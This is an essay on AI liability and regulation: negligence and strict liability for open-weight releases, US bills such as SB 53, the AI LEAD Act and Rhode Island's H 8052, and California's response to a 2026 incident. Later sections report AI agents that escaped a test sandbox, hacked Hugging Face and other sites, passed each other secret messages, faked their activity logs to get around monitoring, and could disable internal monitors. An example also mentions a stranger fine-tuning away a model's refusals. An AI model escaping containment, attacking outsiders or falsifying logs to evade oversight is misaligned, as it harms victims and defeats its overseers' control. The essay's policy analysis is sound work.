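Liability for harm is different from a fine for failing to disclose. Under SB 53, California can fine a large frontier developer that does not publish its safety framework, even if its models hurt nobody, and the state keeps the money. In a liability suit, an injured person must show that the developer is responsible for the injury, and the money goes to that person. A company that published every required document could avoid a fine and still owe large damages for releasing a dangerous model.

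The Great American AI Act, a federal draft by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would enforce its rules on safety plans, incident reports and audits through civil penalties and court orders against large developers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). In October, Trahan proposed a separate draft, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

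Disclosure can still affect a lawsuit. If a company promises in its framework to test every model for cyber risks and then skips a test, a victim's lawyer will show the jury the framework.

### When a stranger modifies the weights

Suppose a non-profit lab publishes a model's weights. A stranger fine-tunes away its refusals and uses it to break into a hospital's computers, and two patients die. The police never find the stranger, so the patients' families sue the lab.

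The victims' most obvious claim is negligence. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists its four elements: the lab had a duty to take reasonable care, it failed to do so, the failure caused the harm, and the victims actually suffered harm. In this case, the victims could easily show that they were harmed, but the other three elements would be harder to prove.

The lab's first defence is that it owed the hospital no duty of care. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) explains that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. But American courts have traditionally hesitated to make people protect strangers from someone else's crime, and the lab had no relationship with either the attacker or the hospital.

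The lab would find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) alludes to a case in which a rat caught fire and set off an explosion in a room where someone was cleaning with petrol. Fire was an obvious danger there, even though nobody could have predicted the rat. The paper argues that if a type of model is known to behave erratically, its developer should not escape liability just because a particular failure was strange. The same reasoning applies to removing safeguards, which people have already done to thousands of open-weight models.

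The stranger's crime complicates the case because a deliberate crime often breaks the legal connection between an earlier mistake and the harm. The connection remains if the risk of such a crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. For example, a hotel that leaves its room keys on an unattended counter is still partly responsible if a thief uses them. The families would argue that publishing a model with strong hacking abilities is similar. The lab would answer that the model has many legitimate uses and that releasing it gave nobody access to this hospital in particular.

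The families must also prove that the model caused the harm, which may be the hardest part. The evidence is on a stranger's computer, and the families may not know which model the attacker used. Even if they do, the lab can argue that the attacker would have succeeded with a different model. The marginal-risk test covers much the same question before release, and the lab's defence is stronger if equally capable models are already online.

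Strict liability would remove one of these obstacles, because the families would not have to show that the lab was careless. They would still have to prove causation, and the lab could still point to the stranger's crime. Courts have long applied strict liability to unusually dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues that developing frontier AI belongs in the same category. The argument is plausible for a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself, but much weaker for the small models that make up most of Hugging Face, since publishing them is common and rarely dangerous.

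A product liability claim would depend on whether the model was defective when the lab released it. The families might say the lab could have used a safer design, for example by filtering hacking material out of the training data, which is harder to undo than trained refusals. Or they might say the lab's warnings were inadequate, although a warning would hardly have stopped a criminal. The lab would reply that the stranger had substantially changed the product. That defence often works for manufacturers, but less well if they should have expected the change. The lab might also argue that product liability doesn't apply to it, because strict product liability traditionally covers businesses that sell things, not people who give them away.

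### What a small risk costs

Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $500 million in harm. The expected cost is $50,000 a year. A company with ten million paying users could cover this by charging each of them half a cent a year. A group that gives its model away has no customers to charge, so it would have to find the money elsewhere. It also couldn't end the risk by retiring its model, as the company could, because copies would remain in circulation.

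This is the cost under strict liability, but negligence gives a different result. According to *Unsettled Law* (2024), the Learned Hand formula makes a party liable for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its likelihood. A yearly safety test that halves the risk prevents $25,000 of expected harm, so a lab that skips it is negligent if the test costs $10,000 but not if it costs $40,000.

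| Yearly cost to a lab that runs the $10,000 test | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Test | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected damages | $25,000 | $0 |
| Total | $35,000 | $10,000 |

Under either rule, the lab has a reason to run the cheaper test and skip the expensive one. Strict liability makes the lab bear the remaining risk, while negligence leaves it with the victims. The table leaves out legal fees, which a careful lab might have to pay even if it won.

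The surest precaution is to keep the weights private. Under the Hand formula, the cost of that precaution includes what the public would lose. If the free model is worth $1 million a year to universities and small companies, an expected harm of $50,000 doesn't make publication negligent. Under strict liability, however, the lab pays for the harm and collects none of the benefit, so it may decide not to publish even if publication would do more good than harm. This is a serious argument for treating open release differently, but it depends on the risk being small. If the yearly chance of disaster were 1 in 100, the expected harm would be $5 million and publication would be negligent by the same formula.

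The lab may also be unable to pay. If it has only $2 million, it can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $200 a year instead of $50,000. Strict liability would do little to discourage a reckless lab with few assets, and the victims would recover less than half a percent of their losses.

### Why liability might be the lighter rule

Under liability rules, developers can release a model without a permit, so no official has to decide in advance which models are too dangerous. Developers choose their own precautions, which makes sense because they know more about their models than a regulator does. They pay only if a model causes harm, which should appeal to critics who think fears of catastrophe are exaggerated. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject licensing, prefer liability partly because it does not depend on predicting risks.

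Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has done the most to develop this approach. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability under tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, directly addresses the main problem with frontier AI, that its developers impose risks on people who have no say in them. Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who saw tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments could regulate AI properly.

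Ordinary damages can't cover the worst disasters. If AI killed most of humanity, nobody would be left to sue, and even a much smaller disaster could bankrupt any company. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging developers for such risks earlier, through punitive damages after smaller accidents. For example, suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, which is an expected harm of $10 million, and a 1-in-10 chance of causing a minor accident that reveals the same flaw. If a court would add $100 million to the damages for the minor accident, the developer's expected extra payment is a tenth of that, or $10 million, which equals the expected harm from the disaster.

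By February 2026, Weil's proposal combined strict liability and punitive damages with compulsory insurance, and the amount of insurance required would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Insurance would help when a lab can't afford to pay damages, but requiring it makes liability look less like a lighter rule than licensing. If a developer can't publish a model without insurance and no insurer will cover a model that strangers can modify, the insurers' refusal has the same effect as denying a licence.

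### Why lawsuits might work like a ban

In a letter about a Rhode Island bill, the trade group TechNet (2025) wrote that "ruinous downstream liability" would "completely foreclose the possibility of open-sourcing large models", because developers could not account for every later misuse. The AI Alliance had a similar fear about New York's RAISE Act, which relied on fines rather than private suits.

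The largest possible loss matters more to those who release open models than the average loss. A cautious board might accept a guaranteed cost of $50,000 a year but refuse a tiny chance of losing everything. Contracts don't help much. A licence can disclaim liability to the people who download a model, but others who are harmed, such as hospital patients, never agreed to it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* mentions indemnity clauses, under which one party promises to cover the other's losses, but such a promise is worthless from an anonymous criminal.

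The critics have a weaker case against ordinary negligence liability. California law already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and developers have published thousands of open-weight models under rules like this, so the possibility of a negligence suit does not amount to a ban. It may discourage more releases as models become capable of greater harm, but liability is partly meant to do that.

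### Caps, insurance and exemptions

Lawmakers could reduce the burden of liability without abandoning it, most simply by requiring only reasonable care, as the final text of SB 1047 did. Careful developers would still be somewhat unsure what a jury would consider reasonable, especially while the industry has few settled standards.

A cap on damages would limit a developer's worst-case loss. With a $10 million cap in the earlier example, the expected cost under strict liability would fall from $50,000 to $1,000 a year. The victims of a $500 million disaster would then need the other $490 million from elsewhere, probably from taxpayers. Insurance would spread the cost, and several small labs might buy a policy together. However, an insurer can make a closed company fix a faulty model after an accident but can do little about published weights, so open developers might pay higher premiums for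 the same model.

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and lets people claim compensation for harm from a defect without proving fault. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, but exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company is liable for defects in it, not the volunteers who wrote it.

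A community lab that publishes a model under the Apache licence and earns nothing from it would probably qualify. Meta's position is less certain, since Llama has a restrictive licence and Meta may have business reasons for giving it away. Even without a price, a release can be commercial if the developer supplies the software in return for personal data, unless it uses the data only to improve things like security or compatibility.

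The exclusion fits the cost example well, because it spares volunteer developers who have no customers to share the cost with. It leaves victims worse off, since a free model can be as dangerous as an expensive one. Victims could still sue the developers for negligence under national law, so the exclusion changes the standard of care but does not give them complete immunity.

### The AI LEAD Act

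Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to apply product liability to AI across the United States. PolicyRisk's *S2937* lists four grounds for suing a developer: it designed the system negligently, failed to warn people properly, broke an explicit promise about the system, or sold one that was already dangerous. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it passed, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg counts among its shortcomings. A developer that published weights years ago can't withdraw them in response.

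The bill limits strict liability if a deployer (someone who puts the system to use) has made a major unauthorised change. This limit may not protect open developers, because most open-source licences authorise people to change the work however they like. A victim could argue that even removing the safeguards was an authorised change. A closed company whose terms forbid tampering would have a clearer defence. The sponsors could fix this by applying the limit to any substantial change outside the developer's control.

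Supporters of the AI LEAD Act mostly represent victims, children and consumers. The US Senate Judiciary Committee's summary lists endorsements from the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and from Encode, Fairplay for Kids and the AI company Bria. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) also endorsed it. Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable For Harmful* argues that consumers currently have no clear way to hold AI companies accountable. The libertarian magazine Reason opposed the bill, arguing in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025) that it would set back American AI and the economy. These arguments are about chatbots and innovation in general, and neither side's case depends on open weights.

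### Rhode Island's strict-liability bill

The bill closest to Weil's approach is the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026). It would make a developer liable "regardless of the degree of care" if its AI system did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime by an adult human. This would apply only if neither the user nor anyone who modified the system intended the conduct or caused it through negligence.

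That last condition matters for open weights. In the hospital case, the stranger intended the attack, so the lab would not be strictly liable under the bill. Senator Victoria Gu, one of the bill's sponsors, said in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* that it was narrowly about accidental harms that the user never intended. It would better fit a case in which a shop asks an AI agent to order stock and the agent breaks into a supplier's system to do so.

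TechNet (2026) nevertheless argued that the bill would discourage open release, because a developer could be liable for a third party's deployment or modification that the developer knew nothing about. That can happen if the third party was careful and meant no harm, but the bill doesn't cover the most frightening cases of misuse. As the cost example shows, a developer that pays for every accident saves money by preventing accidents, so TechNet was wrong to claim that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in safety.

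TechNet had a stronger point about who counts as a developer. The bill's definition includes anyone who fine-tunes an existing model, with no threshold for size, revenue or computation. A student who carefully fine-tuned a downloaded model and shared the result could be liable for an accident nobody foresaw. The previous year's version, Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), applied to "covered models", which had to cost more than $100 million. The 2026 bill keeps the phrase in places but doesn't define it, so the drafters may have removed the threshold without thinking about hobbyists.

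The bill offers two complete defences. One protects a developer whose system met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. The other covers a system that performed badly but did nothing that would be a tort or crime if a person did it. TechNet opposed the bill and called these defences unworkable for general-purpose models, but it accepted some liability, asking instead for a negligence standard with defences based on reasonable care and recognised safety frameworks.

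The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), which represents more than 6,000 businesses, also opposed the bill. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI do not seem to have taken a position, so the open-source argument came from TechNet, and open-source developers may or may not agree with it. Ungovr's *Rhode Island* (2026), a mid-year summary, does not list the bill among the state's enacted AI laws.

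The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about AI risk, published a stricter proposal in July 2026. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), its model bill for state legislatures, would treat frontier AI development as an ultra-hazardous activity if it led to catastrophic harm. Every frontier developer in the chain would be jointly and severally liable, which means victims could collect the full amount from any one of them. In its summary, the Future of Life Institute (2026) adds that "Open-weight releases carry responsibility." A company that published a frontier model could therefore have to pay for a disaster involving another developer's version, then try to recover a share from that developer. But the bill applies only to catastrophic harm and frontier developers, so it would not cover the student whom Rhode Island's bill might.

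### Immunity in return for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed the RISE Act of 2025. Under the text published by the U.S. Congress, a developer would be immune from suits over errors its product made while a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, was using it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card and a specification of how the model should behave, and keep both up to date. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, from the senator's office, says professionals need this information to judge whether a tool suits their work.

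Open developers could meet the RISE Act's conditions more easily than most safety duties, since they usually publish model cards already. A small lab whose model a hospital used to read X-rays would gain real protection. But the Act would not help the lab if a criminal removed the model's safeguards, which is the risk open developers complain about most, because it only covers professionals using a model to serve clients. The Act also doesn't settle whether a published model card still describes the product after someone has modified it.

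California's SB 813 originally offered a much larger reward. Under the March 2025 version, a private organisation approved by the Attorney General could certify a model as safe, and certification would be a defence against any claim for injury or property damage except one for intentional misconduct. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the staff analysis of that version, warned that this would remove the incentive to keep looking for dangers after certification. Even a company that had noticed serious faults in its certified self-driving car could escape liability if the car killed a pedestrian.

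The committee's list of opponents is unusual because it includes both businesses and their usual critics. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, mainly because of vague standards and the limited role for industry. The Consumer Attorneys of California, the Children's Advocacy Institute, TechEquity and the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy opposed it because they wanted people to keep the right to sue. The bill's supporters were Fathom, which hoped to become a certifier, and 21 individuals, including academics. The committee did not list EFF, Mozilla or Hugging Face.

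The shield might have protected open developers less than it appeared to. Certifiers would have had to decide which updates required a new certificate, and a copy fine-tuned by a stranger might not have counted as the certified model. The families in the hospital case could then have argued that the defence didn't apply.

Legislators first weakened the defence to a rebuttable presumption of due care and later removed that too, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The version that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 sets up a voluntary system of outside assessors. In a lawsuit, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A developer can use a good audit to show reasonable care, but isn't automatically liable if it can't afford one. That seems a sensible compromise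 for small labs, although a jury may still wonder why a lab skipped an audit that its competitors had.

### The push to limit liability in 2026

OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have protected frontier developers from lawsuits over the worst disasters. A developer would not have been liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly, if further conditions were met (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). Critical harms included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of $1 billion or more, according to a Wired report reprinted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). Protection for merely careless developers would have been especially valuable to anyone releasing powerful open weights, because victims of an attack by a stranger using the model would usually accuse the developer of carelessness, not intent.

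Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which combined safety plans and incident reports with liability for certain harms to children. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the OpenAI-backed bill was unlikely to pass because it was so weak on corporate responsibility. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading closed labs, disagreed about liability, so the dispute was not simply between open and closed developers.

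In March 2026, the White House proposed another limit in its legislative framework, which recommended that states not penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models, as the National Governors Association's *In Summary* reports. Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares this to the statutes that protect gun manufacturers. The recommendation is almost exactly what the AI Alliance and TechNet had asked for. But it leaves open whether a developer is protected if it was also at fault, for instance because it ignored a test showing that the model would help with an attack. A state could describe the same lawsuit as one about the criminal's conduct or about the developer's design, a difficulty Tran (2026) discusses in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*.

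The politics had changed by October, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and tried to hack a government website. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes an administration that now embraces liability as a way to enforce AI safety. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with criminal and civil penalties. For open weights, the important question is whether such a law would treat the person who runs a modified agent as its developer, its operator or both.

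A bill can also combine liability with control over releases. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that included both a duty of care and a federal power to stop certain releases. Someone who accepts liability as an alternative to licensing might reasonably oppose such a bill.

### Where digital-rights groups stand on lawsuits

The table sets out the positions on four of these proposals.

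| Proposal | Companies and trade groups | Victims', children's and accountability groups | Leading open-source and digital-rights groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Bria in favour | Several in favour | No known position |
| Rhode Island's H 8052 | TechNet and the Business Coalition against | No known position | No known position |
| SB 813 with its original shield | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress against | Four against | None on the committee's list |
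| Illinois SB 3444 | OpenAI in favour, Anthropic for a different bill | No known position | No known position |

Given the last column, we cannot say that these groups accept liability. Their views on other kinds of lawsuit are a better guide. Digital-rights groups often want individuals to be able to sue a company for what the company itself has done. EFF has long argued that privacy laws should let people sue businesses that break them. CDT, Public Knowledge and Demand Progress endorsed the federal whistleblower bill, which would let employees sue an employer for retaliation.

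They are more afraid of suits that make someone pay for publishing a tool or hosting other people's speech. EFF has for decades defended Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from most claims over what their users post. It fears that a site facing such claims will delete lawful material to be safe. A lab that keeps its weights private for fear of being sued over a stranger's crime is doing something similar. EFF's campaign against AB 412 also concerned lawsuits, in that case by copyright owners who could outspend a small developer.

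On this pattern, EFF could support a patient's claim against a company whose medical chatbot gave reckless advice but oppose the same patient's claim against the lab that published the underlying weights. A negligence rule could distinguish the two cases, but only if courts gave substantial weight to the lab's lack of control. CDT has come closest to commenting on the recent proposals. Samir Jain, its vice president of policy, criticised the White House framework's internal contradictions in Engadget's *The White House proposes new AI policy framework that supersedes state laws*, but his complaint concerned the framework as a whole and barely addressed who should pay when a stranger misuses a model.

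A draft federal statute by Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047 who helped propose transparency rules in 2024, is more explicit. It would restrict state rules on how developers design, train and release models, partly on the grounds that such rules hurt start-ups and open-source communities. But it would preserve the common law, including ordinary negligence suits.

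## Does the agreement last when the laws are strengthened?

A group that tolerates a light disclosure law may still fight a stricter one. Legislators made SB 53 lighter shortly before it passed by cutting much of what business groups disliked. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and a state official concluded that SB 53 did not require a report. California's leaders now want a much stronger law, and some of their proposals could limit which models a developer may publish.

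### What legislators cut from SB 53

Legislators narrowed the bill in September 2025 to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. These were the main cuts:

| Provision | Bill in July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
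| Models below the compute threshold | Some covered | Not covered |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Incidents that injure nobody | More kinds reportable | Few kinds reportable |

They also barred cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models and removed contractors from the whistleblower section. For a developer with just over $500 million in revenue, the maximum penalty fell from about 2 percent of annual revenue to 0.2 percent.

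Open developers gained most from the higher revenue threshold. A company that earned $200 million a year and published a frontier model would have needed a full safety protocol under the July bill, but now it needs only the short transparency report. The reduced disclosure about internal use makes no difference to a published model. No leading open-source group had formally objected to any of these provisions, so open developers benefited from a deal legislators made with others.

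Critics complained that the bargain left too little. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law. The San Francisco Public Press, which published the article, asked Wiener's staff why the bill was amended and who had worked on individual edits, but a spokesperson said they could not answer.

Wiener replied in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that he had worked hard with the governor on a bill that was meaningful "and that he would sign". This is a serious answer, because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the year before and New York's governor accepted the RAISE Act only after similar reductions. But it defends the package as a whole, and people outside the negotiations can't know whether Newsom would also have signed a bill with a $10 million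 penalty.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on July 16, 2026 that it had detected and stopped an intrusion. On July 21, OpenAI said the attackers were its own models, which had escaped during a test of their hacking ability. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their agents had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Mission Local adds that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

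SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in the OpenAI incident. The law also excludes some tests, but only in its clause on deception, and only if they are designed to elicit deception. KQED overstates this exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, because OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

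The deception clause may have applied. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. If they did so to get around OpenAI's monitoring, whether the clause applied depends on whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state official testified on August 10 that the attack fell below the threshold. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did not publish their report until late August, so the state may have reached its view without the most relevant evidence.

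The attack also suggests which cuts mattered. Audits would not have begun until 2030, so keeping them would have changed nothing in 2026. The size of the penalty didn't matter either if OpenAI had broken no rule. The injury requirement did matter, since an attack by escaped agents would otherwise have been an obvious candidate for a report. Public risk assessments covering internal use might have helped too, because the models were still inside the company. They could have shown outsiders whether OpenAI had considered such an escape, though a company that had not foreseen it would have had nothing to disclose.

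Even a reportable incident might not have become public, because reports go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests. SB 53 also does not require a developer to notify the victim.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. This is plausible, because the bill would have required incident reports, a duty of care and outside audits. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which sponsored both bills, thinks these duties could have helped prevent losses of control. That is harder to establish. An auditor might have noticed a weak test environment, but OpenAI's own staff, who knew the system better, did not stop the escape. A former OpenAI employee claimed more modestly that SB 1047 would have moved state policy forward by about two years.

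### Compliance and enforcement

Nobody outside the companies knows how well they follow SB 53. At the August 10 hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", though she did not accuse a particular company. Her uncertainty is itself a criticism of the law, because SB 53 was supposed to help officials see more of what developers do.

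From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If officials keep to their reading of the definition, the summary may leave out the attack on Hugging Face. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is sensible for an ordinary data breach but less convincing for an attack that a company's models carried out against the company's wishes, which is close to the danger the law was written to address.

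Most of what the public knows comes from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate, but limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. An auditor with a legal right of access could have examined both. The investigators did useful work without that right, but the limits on their investigation are a good argument for compulsory audits.

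On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and had misled the public about safety. Bonta calls the company's conduct a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that endanger the community (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices. The suit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

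Boone's account of the suit mentions nuisance and deception but no breach of SB 53. If that reflects the complaint, California is relying mainly on general law against a company that its AI statute was written to cover. The nuisance claim should matter to open developers because SB 53's thresholds exempt small labs, while public nuisance has no minimum revenue or amount of computation. If a court accepts that developing a powerful model without adequate safeguards can be a nuisance, a later attorney general might argue the same about publishing weights whose safeguards anyone can remove. That case would differ in an important way, because OpenAI itself was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

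The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. It says California still has to build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One contributor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the working group whose advice SB 53 follows and now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI. Because their sympathy for the law's basic design is unsurprising, the report's list of gaps is more persuasive.

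### The calls for a stronger law

OpenAI was the first major lab to ask for changes. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on August 21 the company proposed extending SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

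The definition closely fits the attack on Hugging Face, but it may be too narrow. It might not cover agents that hijack a website without exposing anything confidential, or agents that disable monitoring inside their own company, which OpenAI later reported some of its agents could do.

Open developers can easily accept this proposal. It applies while only the developer has the model, so it would create no duty for copies that other people have. A lab would need to monitor its own training runs and tests, but could still publish the weights afterwards.

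The legislature's session ended on August 31, ten days after OpenAI's request, and legislators have not yet amended SB 53. They passed two related bills, which WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts among the most discussed of the session. SB 813 no longer includes a liability shield but still sets up a voluntary system of outside assessors, and AB 1405 creates a state registry and standards for AI auditors.

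Newsom then asked for more. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, he told officials to study four changes:

- placing outside auditors inside large developers' labs
- independent checks of the developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, with outsiders regularly testing that it works
- a definition of critical safety incidents that includes the recent losses of control.

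Two of these would restore or extend provisions that legislators had removed a year earlier. At an oversight hearing on SB 53 in late October, Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills. The same month, Anthropic told Newsom that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026). Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 partly because it made existing practice official, and a power to block models goes well beyond existing practice.

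California released its recommendations on November 18. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says that the state, not the companies, should set baseline safety standards, and that independent testing should continue through training, development and deployment. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to report most incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026).

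None of this is law. On December 1 Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that he would issue an order the following week so that agencies could start preparing. Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed one on standards and compulsory evaluations (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). The decision will probably fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has promised "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

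### What the proposals would mean for open weights

The proposals include much more than disclosure. The table sorts them by the kind of rule they would create and shows whether a developer that has published its weights could comply.

| Proposal | Kind of rule | Could an open developer comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor models in training for attacks on outsiders | Disclosure and monitoring | Yes |
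| Report more losses of control, mostly within 48 hours | Disclosure | Yes for its own systems, but unclear for strangers' copies |
| Have outsiders verify frameworks and reports | Audit | Yes, at a cost |
| Test against state standards at every stage | Audit, or licensing if a model must pass before release | Depends on what follows a failed test |
| Shut a model down on the state's order | Emergency restriction | Only for copies it controls |
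| Cap recursive self-improvement | Capability restriction | Yes in its own lab, but not for other people's copies |

The shutdown power is the provision most likely to revive the dispute over SB 1047. Legislators settled that dispute in 2024 by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls. The governor's summary does not mention that limit. If a new law required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a covered model, nobody could lawfully publish the weights of one. If it kept the 2024 limit, open release could continue, but the power would not work on copies of a dangerous model that people had already downloaded. Officials might then turn to the sites that host the model. Newsweek reports that the state is considering several layers of intervention rather than a single switch, so it could treat open and closed models differently.

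*Trust but Verify* expects many governments to want confidence in a model's testing before they "allow" its deployment. If compulsory testing lets a state refuse deployment when it lacks that confidence, it has become licensing, and Jeremy Howard's objections from 2023 apply again. How far they apply depends largely on whether a failed test leads to a published result, a duty to fix the problem or a ban.

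The governor's summary says the baseline standards should apply to "all AI companies", which could also cause conflict. This may be loose wording, since SB 53 covers only frontier developers. Taken literally, though, the phrase would include community labs, and EFF's campaign against AB 412 showed that a digital-rights group can react strongly to a costly duty with no size threshold.

The cap on self-improvement would be hard to define. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, points out that experts have no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. EFF complained about undefined terms in SB 1047 and could make nearly the same complaint here.

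In September, Wiener joined other lawmakers in calling for frontier companies to slow down, but he has not asked for a complete pause. He told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" because people can already download countless open models, many of them from abroad. The availability of these models also limits what a California cap or shutdown order could achieve.

### What Hugging Face wanted

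Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, is also a leading defender of open models, so its views would carry unusual weight. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, called it "quite mind-blowing" that the models had acted autonomously. The company does not seem to have asked California for any particular amendment.

Hugging Face signed the open letter in defence of open-weight models that Nvidia organised that summer, so the attack did not turn it against open release. This is hardly surprising, because the models that attacked it belonged to a closed developer, and one was unreleased. Many of the first proposals after the attack would have burdened OpenAI but not Hugging Face, which would have given up little by supporting them, as with whistleblower protection. Its response to a shutdown power that covered hosting sites would be much better evidence of whether the agreement lasts.

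A law could also help victims like Hugging Face, without regulating model weights, by requiring a developer that discovers its agents have attacked someone to warn the victim as well as the state. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. A smaller host might not have noticed the attack without such a warning.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois has already gone further than California on audits. Its SB 315, enacted in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. *Trust but Verify* counts the Illinois law among those that California's SB 53 inspired.

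It is unclear how open-source and digital-rights groups received SB 315. The letters about SB 1047 from EFF and from Mozilla and its co-signatories did not mention audits. The complaints about audits in SB 1047 and in the first version of New York's RAISE Act came from business and free-market groups.

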